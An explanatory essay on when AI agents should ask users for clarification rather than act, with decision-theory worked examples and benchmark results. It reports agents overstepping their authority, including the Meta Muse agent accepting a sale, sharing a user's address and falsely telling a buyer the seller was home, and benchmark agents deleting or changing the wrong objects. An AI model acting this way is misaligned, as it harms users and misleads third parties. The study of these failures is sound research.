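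Agreement can also come from changing the rule. Another rule originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, but the revision only forbade promoting or condoning them. A neutral answer to a question about the Roman slave trade satisfies the revision but arguably not the original. Most of the seven people who compared the chosen revisions with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning, but the researchers warn that consistent judgements need not match what the rule's author intended. If the author had not settled the point, a clearer rule settles it for the first time, and the author should be the one to approve it.

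### Instructions that pull apart

Conflicts between cues were already part of Grice's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his maxims often conflict, typically when a speaker lacks the evidence to be as informative as the hearer needs. In Grice's example, two people are planning a trip through France, and one would like to visit a friend if it does not take them too far out of their way. He asks where the friend lives, and the other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." Both know this is too vague to plan a route with. The hearer can make sense of the reply by supposing that his companion would have had to guess to name a town, so the reply implies that the companion does not know which town it is.

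The hearer can resolve this clash because people generally care more about truth than about detail. Requests often don't rank the user's goals in this way. The build server's user wants the job done quickly and doesn't want to lose anything valuable, but she has not told the agent how to weigh speed against the risk of loss.

Grice's example also suggests that vagueness can itself be evidence. A user who asks the agent to keep "anything that might matter" would probably have named the files if she had a list in mind, so her wording is fairly weak evidence that she has not worked out what matters. She may instead have been in a hurry, or trusted the agent to know.

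Instructions given at different times can also conflict. Suppose the user tells the agent in the morning to check with her before it deletes anything. At four o'clock she writes, "In meetings until six, please just get the disk sorted." She may be lifting the morning's instruction, she may have forgotten it, or she may assume it still holds. Later instructions usually replace earlier ones, which favours going ahead, but specific instructions usually survive later general ones, which favours checking.

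He and colleagues describe a last-resort canon in American law under which courts give effect to neither of two statutory provisions if lawmakers adopted them together and they truly contradict each other. This would not help much here, since an agent that ignored both messages would have no instruction about deletion.

The agent would do better to check whether the messages really conflict. There may be plenty of work it can finish before six without deleting anything. If not, the reason for the morning's instruction matters. If the user wanted to be consulted because she once lost a week's work, that reason still applies in the afternoon. If she only wanted to watch the agent's first few deletions, and has since approved a dozen, the later message probably does free it to delete without consulting her.

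### The keyboard sale

Software settings can conflict with what people ordinarily expect. Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, found this in September 2026 after he let Muse, a new AI agent from Meta, handle his sales on Facebook Marketplace. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs one sale from his screenshots. Muse agreed to sell a buyer Robb's Logitech keyboard, which was listed for CA$15, gave him Robb's address and arranged for him to come between 8 and 10 in the evening. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 and waited. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available and knew nothing about the visit. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a bad rating.

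Robb first complained that he had approved none of this. SMARTmania's Czech report *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* says he later went through the records with Meta's staff and added that, during setup, the agent had asked whether it could send messages to buyers once or permanently, and he had chosen "Allow Always". The messages followed a template that contained the pickup address, which he had entered himself. Meta said its review found no breach of his privacy settings, and according to Robb it promised to explain the scope of the permission more clearly.

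Both accounts can be true. Robb had allowed the agent to send messages, and accepting an offer on Marketplace is done by sending one. But he told the Associated Press that he had expected the agent to check with him before it shared his address or accepted offers (*He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). That expectation is reasonable, because a person who lets a friend answer enquiries about a keyboard doesn't usually mean that the friend can also agree to a sale and send a stranger to their home. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* attributes the problem to the difference between permission for a task and approval of each action within it.

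The agent's setting therefore conflicted with common practice. Meta's description of the product did not resolve the conflict. It had said that Muse asks permission for sensitive actions such as sending email or making purchases, so a user could easily expect it to ask before a sale too.

Robb seems to have already known what he wanted, at least as he later described it. He expected to approve each deal but hadn't said so, and a single question would have revealed this. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* quotes the instruction he gave afterwards: "Don't agree for pickup unless you check with me."

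Two of the agent's other mistakes did not come from unclear limits, and a clearer permission prompt would not have prevented them. It told a buyer that Robb was at home without knowing whether he was, which no plausible reading of his wishes would have allowed. On another item, the Los Angeles Times reports, Muse apparently suggested that he would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that as an error.

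### Telling a real gap from a careless reading

The most common sign of a careless reading is that the agent has not checked something it easily could have. If the build server has a file of instructions, a log of past clean-ups or a message from last week about the experiments, an agent that has not opened them has learned only that it does not know what the user wants. The same is true of an agent that has not read the rest of the user's message, since people often qualify an instruction two sentences after giving it.

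The agent should also be able to state the competing readings and point to some evidence for each. It can do this with the four o'clock message, because she is busy and wants the job finished, but she asked that morning to approve deletions. If the agent has only one reading and a general feeling that something might go wrong, the request is probably clear enough. An agent that ignores the circumstances can find some ambiguity in almost any sentence, like a servant who asks whether the soupmeat money is a present.

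Second readers can help, as in the experiment by He and colleagues. The agent could give the request and all the relevant context to several other models and see whether they disagree. If one disagrees only because it overlooked a line, pointing out the line resolves the disagreement. If they have all seen the same facts and still weigh them differently, the request is more likely to be indeterminate. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the models may share a habit such as reading permissions too broadly.

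Timing can also reveal a careless reading. If an agent starts to have doubts about a limit only when the limit gets in its way, it should be suspicious of those doubts. It can ask itself whether it would have read the instruction the same way at the start of the task, before it knew which reading would let it finish.

The most informative sign is probably how further evidence changes the agent's estimate. When the user has a firm view, a few relevant documents usually push the estimate strongly in one direction, as the draft of her paper did for the only copy of its results. For the half-abandoned experiments, the agent might learn that she has not mentioned the project since January, and then that she recently saved an article on the same subject. Both facts are relevant, but together they leave the estimate near where it started. If the agent kept searching, it would mostly learn what she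 will have to consider when she decides.

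## When a question is worth its cost

The agent could ask the user what should happen to the folder, but the answer may not be worth her time. Decision theory has a standard measure of an answer's worth, the value of information, which is how much the expected result improves when someone learns the answer before choosing. Howard Raiffa, Robert Schlaifer and Ronald Howard developed the idea in the 1960s, and *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents that have to choose between asking and acting.

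The agent first works out the expected loss of each action, given what it knows now, and picks the lowest. It then considers each answer she might give, finds the best action after that answer, and averages the resulting losses according to how likely the answers are. If *L*(*a*, *s*) is the loss from action *a* when her wishes are *s*, and E is the average over her possible wishes, a question that reveals *s* is worth

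min over *a* of E[*L*(*a*, *s*)] − E[min over *a* of *L*(*a*, *s*)].

The agent should ask if the value of the answer is greater than the cost of asking. That value is never negative, because the agent could ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway.

### The folder in minutes

Suppose the agent estimates a 20% chance that the user wants the folder. If the agent deletes it, she loses 600 minutes reproducing the outputs if she wanted them, and nothing if she didn't. If the agent leaves the folder alone, someone has to spend 60 minutes finding the space elsewhere, whether or not she wants it. These figures are invented, but the agent would need rough guesses like these.

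If the agent doesn't ask, deleting the folder has an expected loss of 0.2 × 600 = 120 minutes and leaving it loses 60, so the agent should leave it. If the agent asks, there is a 20% chance that she says to keep the folder, which loses 60 minutes, and an 80% chance that she says to delete it, which loses nothing, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes. Asking therefore reduces the expected loss by 60 − 12 = 48 minutes, before counting the time the question takes her. If it takes her 10 minutes, including the interruption, the agent should ask.

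The question is worth the most, 54 minutes, when there is a 10% chance that she wants the folder, because deleting it and leaving it then have the same expected loss. At a 50% chance, when the agent is least sure what she wants, the question is worth only 30 minutes, because leaving the folder alone is clearly the better guess. An agent that asks whenever it is unsure about her wishes will therefore ask some questions that hardly affect what it does.

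In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) measured this waste. Their assistant answered ambiguous factual questions and could first ask a simulated user what they meant. One version estimated the value of the user's reply when deciding whether to ask. Versions that asked to reduce uncertainty answered nearly as well, but with one of the models they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

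A question is worth nothing if every answer would lead to the same action. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes Ask2Decide, a test of agents that includes, as controls, facts that would not change the agent's action. A program that solves for the best plan calculates how much the agent could lose by not knowing each fact, so the test doesn't rely on human judgment of whether a question was worthwhile.

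The rule also factors in the stakes, unlike a simple confidence threshold. Dong and colleagues compared an animal-guessing game with a medical diagnosis. Each question carried the same penalty in both, but a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct guess. In the diagnosis, the agent using the rule kept asking for several rounds after an agent with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped.

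### Adding an option she can undo

Suppose the agent can also move the folder to an archive, where the user could get it back. Copying it and keeping track of it takes 15 minutes, whether or not she wants the folder.

| Action | Loss if she wants the folder (20%) | Loss if she does not (80%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 600 | 0 | 120 |
| Leave it | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Archive it | 15 | 15 | 15 |

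Without asking, the agent would archive the folder and lose 15 minutes. With an answer, it would archive the folder if she wanted it and delete it if she didn't, for an expected loss of 0.2 × 15 = 3 minutes, so asking now saves only 12. If asking takes 10 minutes, it is barely worthwhile. If it takes 20, the agent should archive the folder without asking, though a 20-minute question would have been well worth asking before.

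Before asking a question, the agent should look for an action that the user could easily reverse. This only works if the action really is reversible. Archiving a folder to a disk that the provider wipes every month, for example, only delays its deletion.

A chance to correct the agent afterwards has a similar effect. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let their simulated users reject an answer and explain what was wrong with it. The assistant that calculated the value of asking then asked fewer questions and needed less help in total, counting both replies to its questions and corrections. Every other method needed more help in the same comparison, which used a small Llama model. But a user can correct a wrong answer in a chat before it does any damage, while correcting an agent that has deleted a folder won't bring the folder back.

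### Doing nothing, asking or acting

An agent can avoid repeating the calculation each time by turning the results into cut-off probabilities. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), did this for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the user's email and offered to put meetings in their calendar. A text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted help with scheduling. Depending on where that probability fell relative to the cut-offs, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

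Horvitz started with the choice between acting and doing nothing. *B* is how much worse acting is than doing nothing when the user doesn't want the action, and *G* is how much better acting is when they do. The two choices have equal expected value when the probability that the user wants the action is *B* / (*B* + *G*). In the example without the archive, *B* is 600 − 60 = 540 and *G* is 60, so the agent should delete the folder only if it is at least 90% sure that she would agree.

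Asking splits this threshold in two. When the user doesn't want the action, asking usually does less harm than acting. When they do want it, asking is usually a little worse than just going ahead. There is then a middle range of probabilities where asking is best. If a question costs the build server's user 10 minutes, the agent should:

- leave the folder alone if the chance that she would agree to lose it is below about 17%;
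- ask her if the chance is between 17% and 98%;
- delete the folder if the chance is above 98%.

When the agent can also archive, the range in which it should ask shrinks to between 67% and 98%, and below 67% it should archive. If a question takes 15 minutes or more, the agent should never ask.

The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold. Users could also set LookOut's thresholds for asking and acting directly, which is easier than putting a value on every outcome.

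Doing nothing was nearly harmless in LookOut, since the user could still open the calendar by hand. For an agent with a release due tonight, doing nothing does some harm, so the agent needs to estimate how much.

### When more than one option survives

These methods need a probability, and a language model's stated confidence is often a poor estimate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction to check the model's confidence against past cases with known answers.

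In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one metal. The language model lists up to four possible actions, and KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a confidence score. If exactly one option passes a cut-off, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

KnowNo sets the cut-off using about 400 example situations that people have labelled with the correct action. For each one, it subtracts the model's confidence in the correct option from 1. In the basic version, if the robot is to be right at least 85% of the time, KnowNo sorts these figures from lowest to highest and takes the 341st. Suppose that figure is 0.7. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option to which the model gives a confidence of at least 0.3. The correct option will then be among them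 at least 85% of the time, provided new situations come from the same mix as the examples.

In a test where a robot arm sorted toy food by a simulated person's tastes, the robot using KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps. A simpler method that relied on the model's raw confidence had to ask at 72% of steps to plan equally well. Both completed nearly three-quarters of the tasks, while a robot that never asked completed 38%. KnowNo also reached its target success rate for plans with GPT-3.5, a worse model that was biased toward certain answer letters, but it had to ask in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

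KnowNo controls how often the robot is wrong, but not how much harm its mistakes do. Suppose the agent on the build server is 0.8 confident that it may delete the folder and 0.2 confident that it should keep it. With a cut-off of 0.3, deletion is the only option left, so the agent deletes the folder without asking, which is the worst choice in the table above. A stricter target would make the agent ask here, but it would also make it ask more often about trivial things. Separate targets for actions with very different consequences would make more sense.

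The guarantee also requires a correct answer for each example and a person who answers faithfully. Ren and colleagues extended the method to cases with several acceptable options, such as a person who asks for a soda and would be happy with Coke or Sprite. Lieber's choice between butcher and stall fits that extension well, but a user who hasn't decided about a folder does not, because nobody can yet label any option as acceptable.

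### Doubt about the action and doubt about the request

Low confidence doesn't always call for a question to the user. An agent may doubt what the user wants, or it may doubt that a command will work, in which case the user probably can't help. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents report these two kinds of doubt separately. Before each action, the agent rates its confidence in the action and how incomplete the request is, from 0 (exactly one correct interpretation) to 1 (critical details missing). If the incompleteness rating is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification.

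Matsnev tested this with five language models on simulated shopping and household tasks, after removing details such as a colour or an object from half of the requests. The score was F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were needed with the share of incomplete requests it noticed. Averaged over the models, agents that gave separate ratings scored 0.46 on shopping and 0.68 on household tasks. Agents that reported a single confidence score got 0.18 and 0.39, and those that also kept a record of their earlier scores got 0.21 and 0.50.

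This is a clear improvement, but the scores are still low. When half the requests are incomplete, an agent that always asks gets an F1 of 0.67. The new method scored much lower than that on shopping and about the same on household tasks. It did make more correct decisions on household tasks, at 68% compared with 50% for always asking. On shopping it was right about half the time, which is no better than chance.

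The extra ratings may also distract the agent from its work. Average task success across all tests fell from 28.6% with a single score to 27.0% with separate ratings. Matsnev found that some agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task.

On the rating scale, a score of 0.5 means that the user "likely has a specific preference" they didn't state. That was true in the tests, because every shortened request was cut from a complete one and the missing details could be restored. The method may be good at finding unstated intentions, but the results provide little evidence about whether it can find things the user hasn't decided.

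### When the estimates are wrong

An overconfident agent is most likely to skip the questions it most needs, because it judges the value of asking from its own estimates. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the user wants the folder, when the available evidence supports 20%. It expects to lose 6 minutes by deleting the folder and thinks a question is worth about 5 minutes, so it deletes the folder without asking. At 20%, the expected loss is 120 minutes. The agent doesn't archive the folder instead, because it expects to lose 15 minutes by archiving and only 6 by deleting.

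Such overconfidence seems common. In Matsnev's tests, GPT-5.1's stated confidence was higher than its success rate with every method on every benchmark. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less accurate for diagnosing diseases.

Their results also show how bad estimates can hurt the rule. It matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings, but lost in one test at the two highest question costs. At the highest cost, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks, because it asks only when it expects to gain. Unless the gap was due to chance, the agent overestimated how much the answers would help.

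As a safeguard, the agent can run the calculation backwards. Deleting the folder is better than archiving it only if the chance that she wants it is below 15/600, or 2.5%. The agent can then ask whether its evidence makes it more than 97.5% sure that she doesn't want it. This is easier to judge than whether the chance is 1% or 5%, and old file dates alone are not enough.

The agent may also have missed the best option. If it never thinks of archiving, it will overestimate how much the question is worth. If the user knows of a half-empty disk, the agent will underestimate it, because she could offer a solution the agent didn't consider. Dong and colleagues limited their agent to questions with a fixed set of answers so that it could calculate their value. KnowNo's fifth option partly fixes the problem by letting the person supply an action that the robot didn't list.

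Finally, she may not reply in time. If there is a 25% chance that she sees the message before the agent has to act, the question is worth 0.25 × 48 = 12 minutes, minus any time lost by waiting. The agent can reduce that loss by clearing caches or doing other work while it waits. It also needs a limit on how long to wait and a cautious default if she doesn't answer. LookOut withdrew its question after a while, and waited longer when it estimated that the user was more likely to want help.

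### When she has not decided

If the user has already decided about the folder, the 20% is the agent's uncertainty about her decision, and her answer removes it. If she hasn't decided, the 20% is a forecast of what she will decide. The arithmetic is the same in that case, but two of its assumptions become doubtful.

This assumes that the user can answer quickly. A user who is keeping the files for a paper can answer in seconds, but one who has half abandoned a project might need half an hour to decide whether she will return to it. The question would still be worth asking if the agent could only delete the folder or leave it, because the answer is worth 48 minutes, but not if the agent could also archive the folder, because the answer is then worth only 12 minutes.

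The other assumption is that her answer is right. People often form a preference while answering, so a hurried answer may differ from what she would decide after thinking it over. Suppose the two agree 90% of the time, whichever way she would finally decide. If she says "delete", there is a 2.7% chance that she would later want the folder, so deleting it has an expected loss of about 16 minutes. Allowing for both possible answers, the expected loss after asking is about 28 minutes, and the value of the question falls from 48 minutes to 32.

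If the agent can archive the folder, asking has no value, because even after hearing "delete", the agent would expect to lose 16 minutes by deleting the folder and 15 by archiving it. It should therefore archive the folder and let her decide when she has time. Even this calculation is biased toward asking, since it assumes that she would reach one answer if she thought about it properly.

Counting only minutes also ignores the annoyance some people would feel on learning that an agent had decided something on their behalf, even if it guessed correctly. An agent could count this annoyance as an extra loss from acting without asking, but it would have little basis for choosing the number. It is more practical for the agent to ask about choices the user would regard as her own, such as whether to give up on a project, even when the calculated gain from asking is small.

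### Questions she can answer

A question has no value if the user can't answer it. "Which files matter?" requires her to remember everything on a machine she rarely looks at. She could answer a question about one named folder if the agent tells her what is in it. In Ask2Decide, the simulated person who has the missing facts answers only questions about a specific object.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, found that training can lead a model to ask vague questions. If the simulated user revealed the goal in reply to any question, the model could earn its reward without learning to ask good ones. They used a stricter simulated user that gave information only in reply to specific, relevant questions, and they rewarded the model according to how much the answer raised the probability it assigned to the true goal.

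They then used the trained model to ask questions on behalf of agents doing retail and airline tasks. Without questions, the agents completed 15.4% of the tasks. An untrained model asked 4.2 questions per task, and success fell to 14.9%. A model trained to ask questions that another AI rated as good asked 2.9, and success fell to 13.2%. The model trained with their own reward asked only 1.3, and success rose to 17.8%. The differences are small, and only 50 of the tasks involved airlines, but they suggest that questions another AI rates as good don't always get useful information.

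A question is easier to answer if the user can see why the agent is asking and what depends on her reply. The agent should ask about something she knows or can decide, not whether a file is a duplicate when it can compare the files itself. She may be reading on her phone between meetings, so the message should include the facts she needs rather than link to a server log.

### Timing, batching and options

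A question loses value as the agent does work that depends on the answer. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by removing information from tasks and giving it to the agent after 10% to 90% of the usual number of steps. The score was the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

On one set of tool-use tasks, agents scored 0.40 if they never learned a missing detail of the goal and 0.80 if they knew it from the start. Agents that learned it after 10% of the steps scored 0.78, but those that learned it after 30% scored only 0.50, and by 70% the information no longer helped. Information about which data to use was less urgent. Agents that received it halfway through still scored slightly higher than those that never did (0.36 compared with 0.33).

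The pattern was different for missing rules and thresholds, which are closest to the limits discussed here. On coding tasks, agents that learned such a rule after 90% of the steps still scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 if they never learned it. This contradicts the claim in Gulati and colleagues' summary that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Some of their groups were very small, with as few as five cases.

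An agent should therefore ask about the goal at the start, but it can't ask about the folder before finding it. After that, asking is equally useful at any point until the agent deletes the folder, and useless afterward. Looking through the whole disk before deleting anything gives the agent more time to ask and lets it ask all its questions together.

Asking several questions in one message saves time because much of the time a question takes comes from the interruption. Suppose each interruption takes 8 minutes of the user's time and each answer takes another 2. Three separate questions take 30 minutes, but three in one message take 14. A question expected to save only 5 minutes isn't worth its own interruption, but the agent should add it to a message it is already sending. The agent should leave out questions that depend on earlier answers, and it shouldn't delay an urgent question to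 wait for others.

There is little direct evidence on batching questions. In the closest study, by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, an assistant had to ask all its questions before starting a cooking task, while the alternatives could ask as they went. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the simulated users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask on these tasks, and asked about a fifth as many questions. But it also chose its questions differently, so the result shows only that asking everything first can work.

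Offering options makes a question quicker to answer, and it tells the user about actions she may not know are possible. The agent might write:

> "I need about 200 GB for tonight's release. Removing the old experiment outputs would free that much. Nobody has opened them for two years, but they took three weeks of computing time to produce. Should I archive them, delete them permanently, leave them and look for space elsewhere, or do something else?"

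The choice of options can influence her answer, just as the wording can. If the agent offered only deletion or a failed release, she would probably agree to deletion. Archiving belongs on the list because it lets her put off the decision about the project, and the last sentence lets her suggest another option, such as using the half-empty disk down the hall.

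## Whether AI agents ask when they should

An agent can judge whether a question is worth asking only if it notices that its instructions leave something out. To test whether agents notice such gaps, researchers have removed details from tasks and recorded whether the agent asked, guessed or stopped.

### How often agents guess

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested agents on work similar to maintaining a build server. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers 69 kinds of software operations task, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They based each one on a real incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documented behaviour.

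For each task they wrote one complete instruction and then varied it along three axes:

- **Intent:** four levels, from a fully stated action to wording that leaves the agent to judge whether the user wants it to act now.
- **Target:** four levels, from one uniquely named object to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several.
- **Potential damage:** two levels, a contained system or a shared one where a mistake affects other people and nobody can undo it.

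This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. Every version of a task had the same files, tools and correct action, so differences in behaviour came from the wording.

After each run, a program compared the system with its earlier state. An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required, for example by running a command that also affected other objects. The researchers switched off approval prompts, so only the agent's judgement could prevent damage. They tested three models in three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and OpenCode, which can run models from different companies.

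| Harness and model | Acted | Overstepped (all runs) | Overstepped (runs in which it acted) | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |

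The paper's abstract gives the range as 55.8% to 67.8% "of runs", but these percentages count only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The agents differed much more in how often they acted than in how well they acted. DeepSeek-v4 almost never asked and overstepped most often, but it also did exactly the right thing most often, in 36.8% of runs.

These percentages don't predict how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Three-quarters of the prompts didn't fully specify the target, and a real workplace offers more clues about what the user means. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are also among their makers' smaller models, so the results are weak evidence about the largest ones.

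Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a wider range of work in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and built 286 tasks from them in areas such as office work, travel, shopping and finance. In the paper's opening example, a user asks an agent only to suggest which emails she could archive or delete, but the agent archives and deletes some of them itself. She loses nothing important.

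Each task in the AuthorizationBench benchmark comes with a list of actions that would exceed the user's instruction. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in total. The agent took at least one of the listed actions in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in the same harness. Among runs that completed the task, the rate was 19.1%, so completion did not indicate that the agent had stayed within its instructions.

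The lower rate does not show progress since UnderSpecBench, because AuthorizationBench uses different tasks, counts only the actions its makers listed in advance, and lets agents ask a simulated user for help.

### What prompts a question

In UnderSpecBench, vagueness about the target hurt agents' performance the most. When the instruction named a unique target, agents that acted did exactly the right thing 67.9% of the time, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest targets. They should have acted far less often when the target was that vague, but the share of runs in which they acted fell only from 70.9% to 59.5%.

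The agents did ask more often as the target became vaguer. Vaguer intent had a less regular effect. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked in 30%, 34%, 63% and 50% of runs as the intent became vaguer over four levels.

Potential damage made little difference to whether agents acted or asked. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked in 47% of runs with greater potential damage and 42% with less, which Ji and colleagues treat as essentially no change. They suggest that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of three branches the user means, while danger doesn't indicate that any fact is missing.

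This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't justify the behaviour, because an answer is more useful when more is at stake. An agent that ignores the stakes will fail to ask some of the most useful questions. The test was fairly weak, however, because it had only two levels of potential damage and the agents learned about the damage only from the wording.

AuthorizationBench supports the same conclusion. It includes 91 pairs of tasks in which overstepping would cause direct harm, such as lost data or money, in one task but not the other. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where it would cause such harm and 20.8% where it would not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Of the four models, only Gemini 3.8 Flash overstepped clearly less often when doing so would cause direct harm.

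Agents can also fail to notice that information is missing. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 real reports of software problems that human annotators had judged complete. GPT-4o rewrote them as short summaries, leaving out details such as code and error messages. Each agent received either the full report or the summary and could question a simulated user who had the full report. An agent that always asked, or never asked, would make the right choice half the time.

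Claude Sonnet 4 did best. When told it could ask if anything was unclear, it failed to ask questions on 44% of the summaries and asked needlessly on 8% of the full reports. When told that questions were critical to success, those figures fell to 18% and 3%. Given the same encouragement, Claude Sonnet 3.5 began to ask questions on 36% of the full reports, Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly everything, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

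These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at noticing gaps. But gaps could be harder to notice in real work, because real incomplete reports usually keep more technical detail than the test's conspicuously thin summaries. Some evidence suggests that the problem persists. *CONTRA* (2026), which presents a method for choosing questions, reports that approaches that leave the decision to the model often miss necessary questions. Its tests used coding agents built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and other recent models.

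In ordinary use, nobody marks which requests are incomplete, so it is only possible to count how often agents ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) does this for Claude Code with data from about 500,000 sessions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reasons it stopped were:

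- to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%);
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%);
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%);
- to request missing credentials or access (12%);
- to get approval before acting (11%).

This is encouraging, since complex tasks probably contain more gaps. It is consistent with the results on potential damage, because a task's complexity doesn't determine how much damage it can do. A one-line command can delete a database. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may account for some of the pattern. A Claude model sorted the stops into these categories, and the data come from one company's product in late 2025 and early 2026.

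### Whether asking helps

Questions help when the agent lacks a fact that the user has. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also required agents to ask about every summary before starting work. All six models then solved significantly more problems than they did from the summaries alone, and the largest improvement was 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. The simulated user was unusually helpful, though. It could even tell the agent which files to change, which people reporting a problem often don't know.

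The number of questions mattered less than their content. When required to ask, Qwen 3 Coder asked the user about six questions per report and learned little more than Claude Sonnet 4 did with four. The two Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only about what they could not find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about details of the code that the user did not know. Llama asked very general questions, such as whether any workarounds existed, and learned the least.

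It is less clear that asking keeps agents within their limits. In AuthorizationBench, agents consulted the simulated user before finishing the task in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the others. The rate was lower in runs with a consultation for every model and harness, and the difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and area of work.

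This association doesn't show that asking prevented oversteps. The analysis did not adjust for the individual task, and some tasks may both invite a question and offer little temptation to overstep. The agent may also be more cautious in some runs, and so ask more and overstep less. Either would produce a gap even if the answers had no effect on what the agent did.

The timing of the questions also complicates the comparison. In 214 of the 313 runs in which the agent both overstepped and asked at least one question, every question came after the first overstep, too late to prevent it. Nearly all of these runs still count as runs with a consultation, which makes asking look less useful than it may be when the agent asks in time. The comparison is therefore biased in both directions, and it is hard to tell which bias is larger.

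A randomised experiment that let the agent ask in half the runs and removed the option in the other half could settle whether asking reduces overstepping. The published figures allow only a rough check. Agents consulted the user in 28% of runs at low reasoning effort and 36% at high effort, yet the overall rate of overstepping barely changed, from 19.3% to 19.1%. Even if asking caused the entire 7.6-point gap in overstepping between runs with and without consultation, eight more consultations per hundred runs would lower the rate by only about 0.6 points. The check is therefore weak evidence on whether asking works, but it suggests that asking slightly more often, with questions of the same quality and timing, would prevent few oversteps.

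### Why training discourages questions

The reluctance to ask probably comes partly from how developers train language models. In a common method, people choose the better of two replies to the same message, and training then makes the model more likely to produce replies like those they chose. If people judge only the reply in front of them, they are less likely to choose a question, because its benefit comes later.

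Suppose a request has two readings, and 70% of the people who might send it mean the first. They will usually prefer a reply that acts on that reading to one that asks which they meant. The other 30% may prefer the question. The direct reply wins the comparison 70 to 30, although asking would have given almost everyone what they wanted after one more exchange. A model trained on many such comparisons learns to act on the most common reading.

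In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) simulated the next turn of the conversation and judged each reply by what followed, so that a good question could get credit for the better answer it led to. In question-answering tests, models trained this way did better than models trained on the usual single-turn judgements. The method could also teach a model to choose when to ask. These results support their explanation, at least for questions with short factual answers.

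Agents also learn from tasks with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Ji and colleagues argue that rewarding completion selects for a bias toward action, but their benchmark did not test how training affects agents. Their argument makes sense because, if nobody in the training environment can reply, asking a question uses a step and earns no reward, while guessing sometimes succeeds.

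Qwen 3 Coder's behaviour fits the argument. When the simulated user told it which files to change, it often searched the code for them anyway. Vijayvargiya and colleagues thought it was following a set routine for this kind of problem. An agent trained mainly on tasks it has to solve alone could easily learn such a routine, though the researchers did not examine the model's training.

### Changing the software or the training

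Encouraging an agent to ask is the easiest remedy, but in the experiment with the shortened reports, it helped one model, made another ask too much and left a third unchanged.

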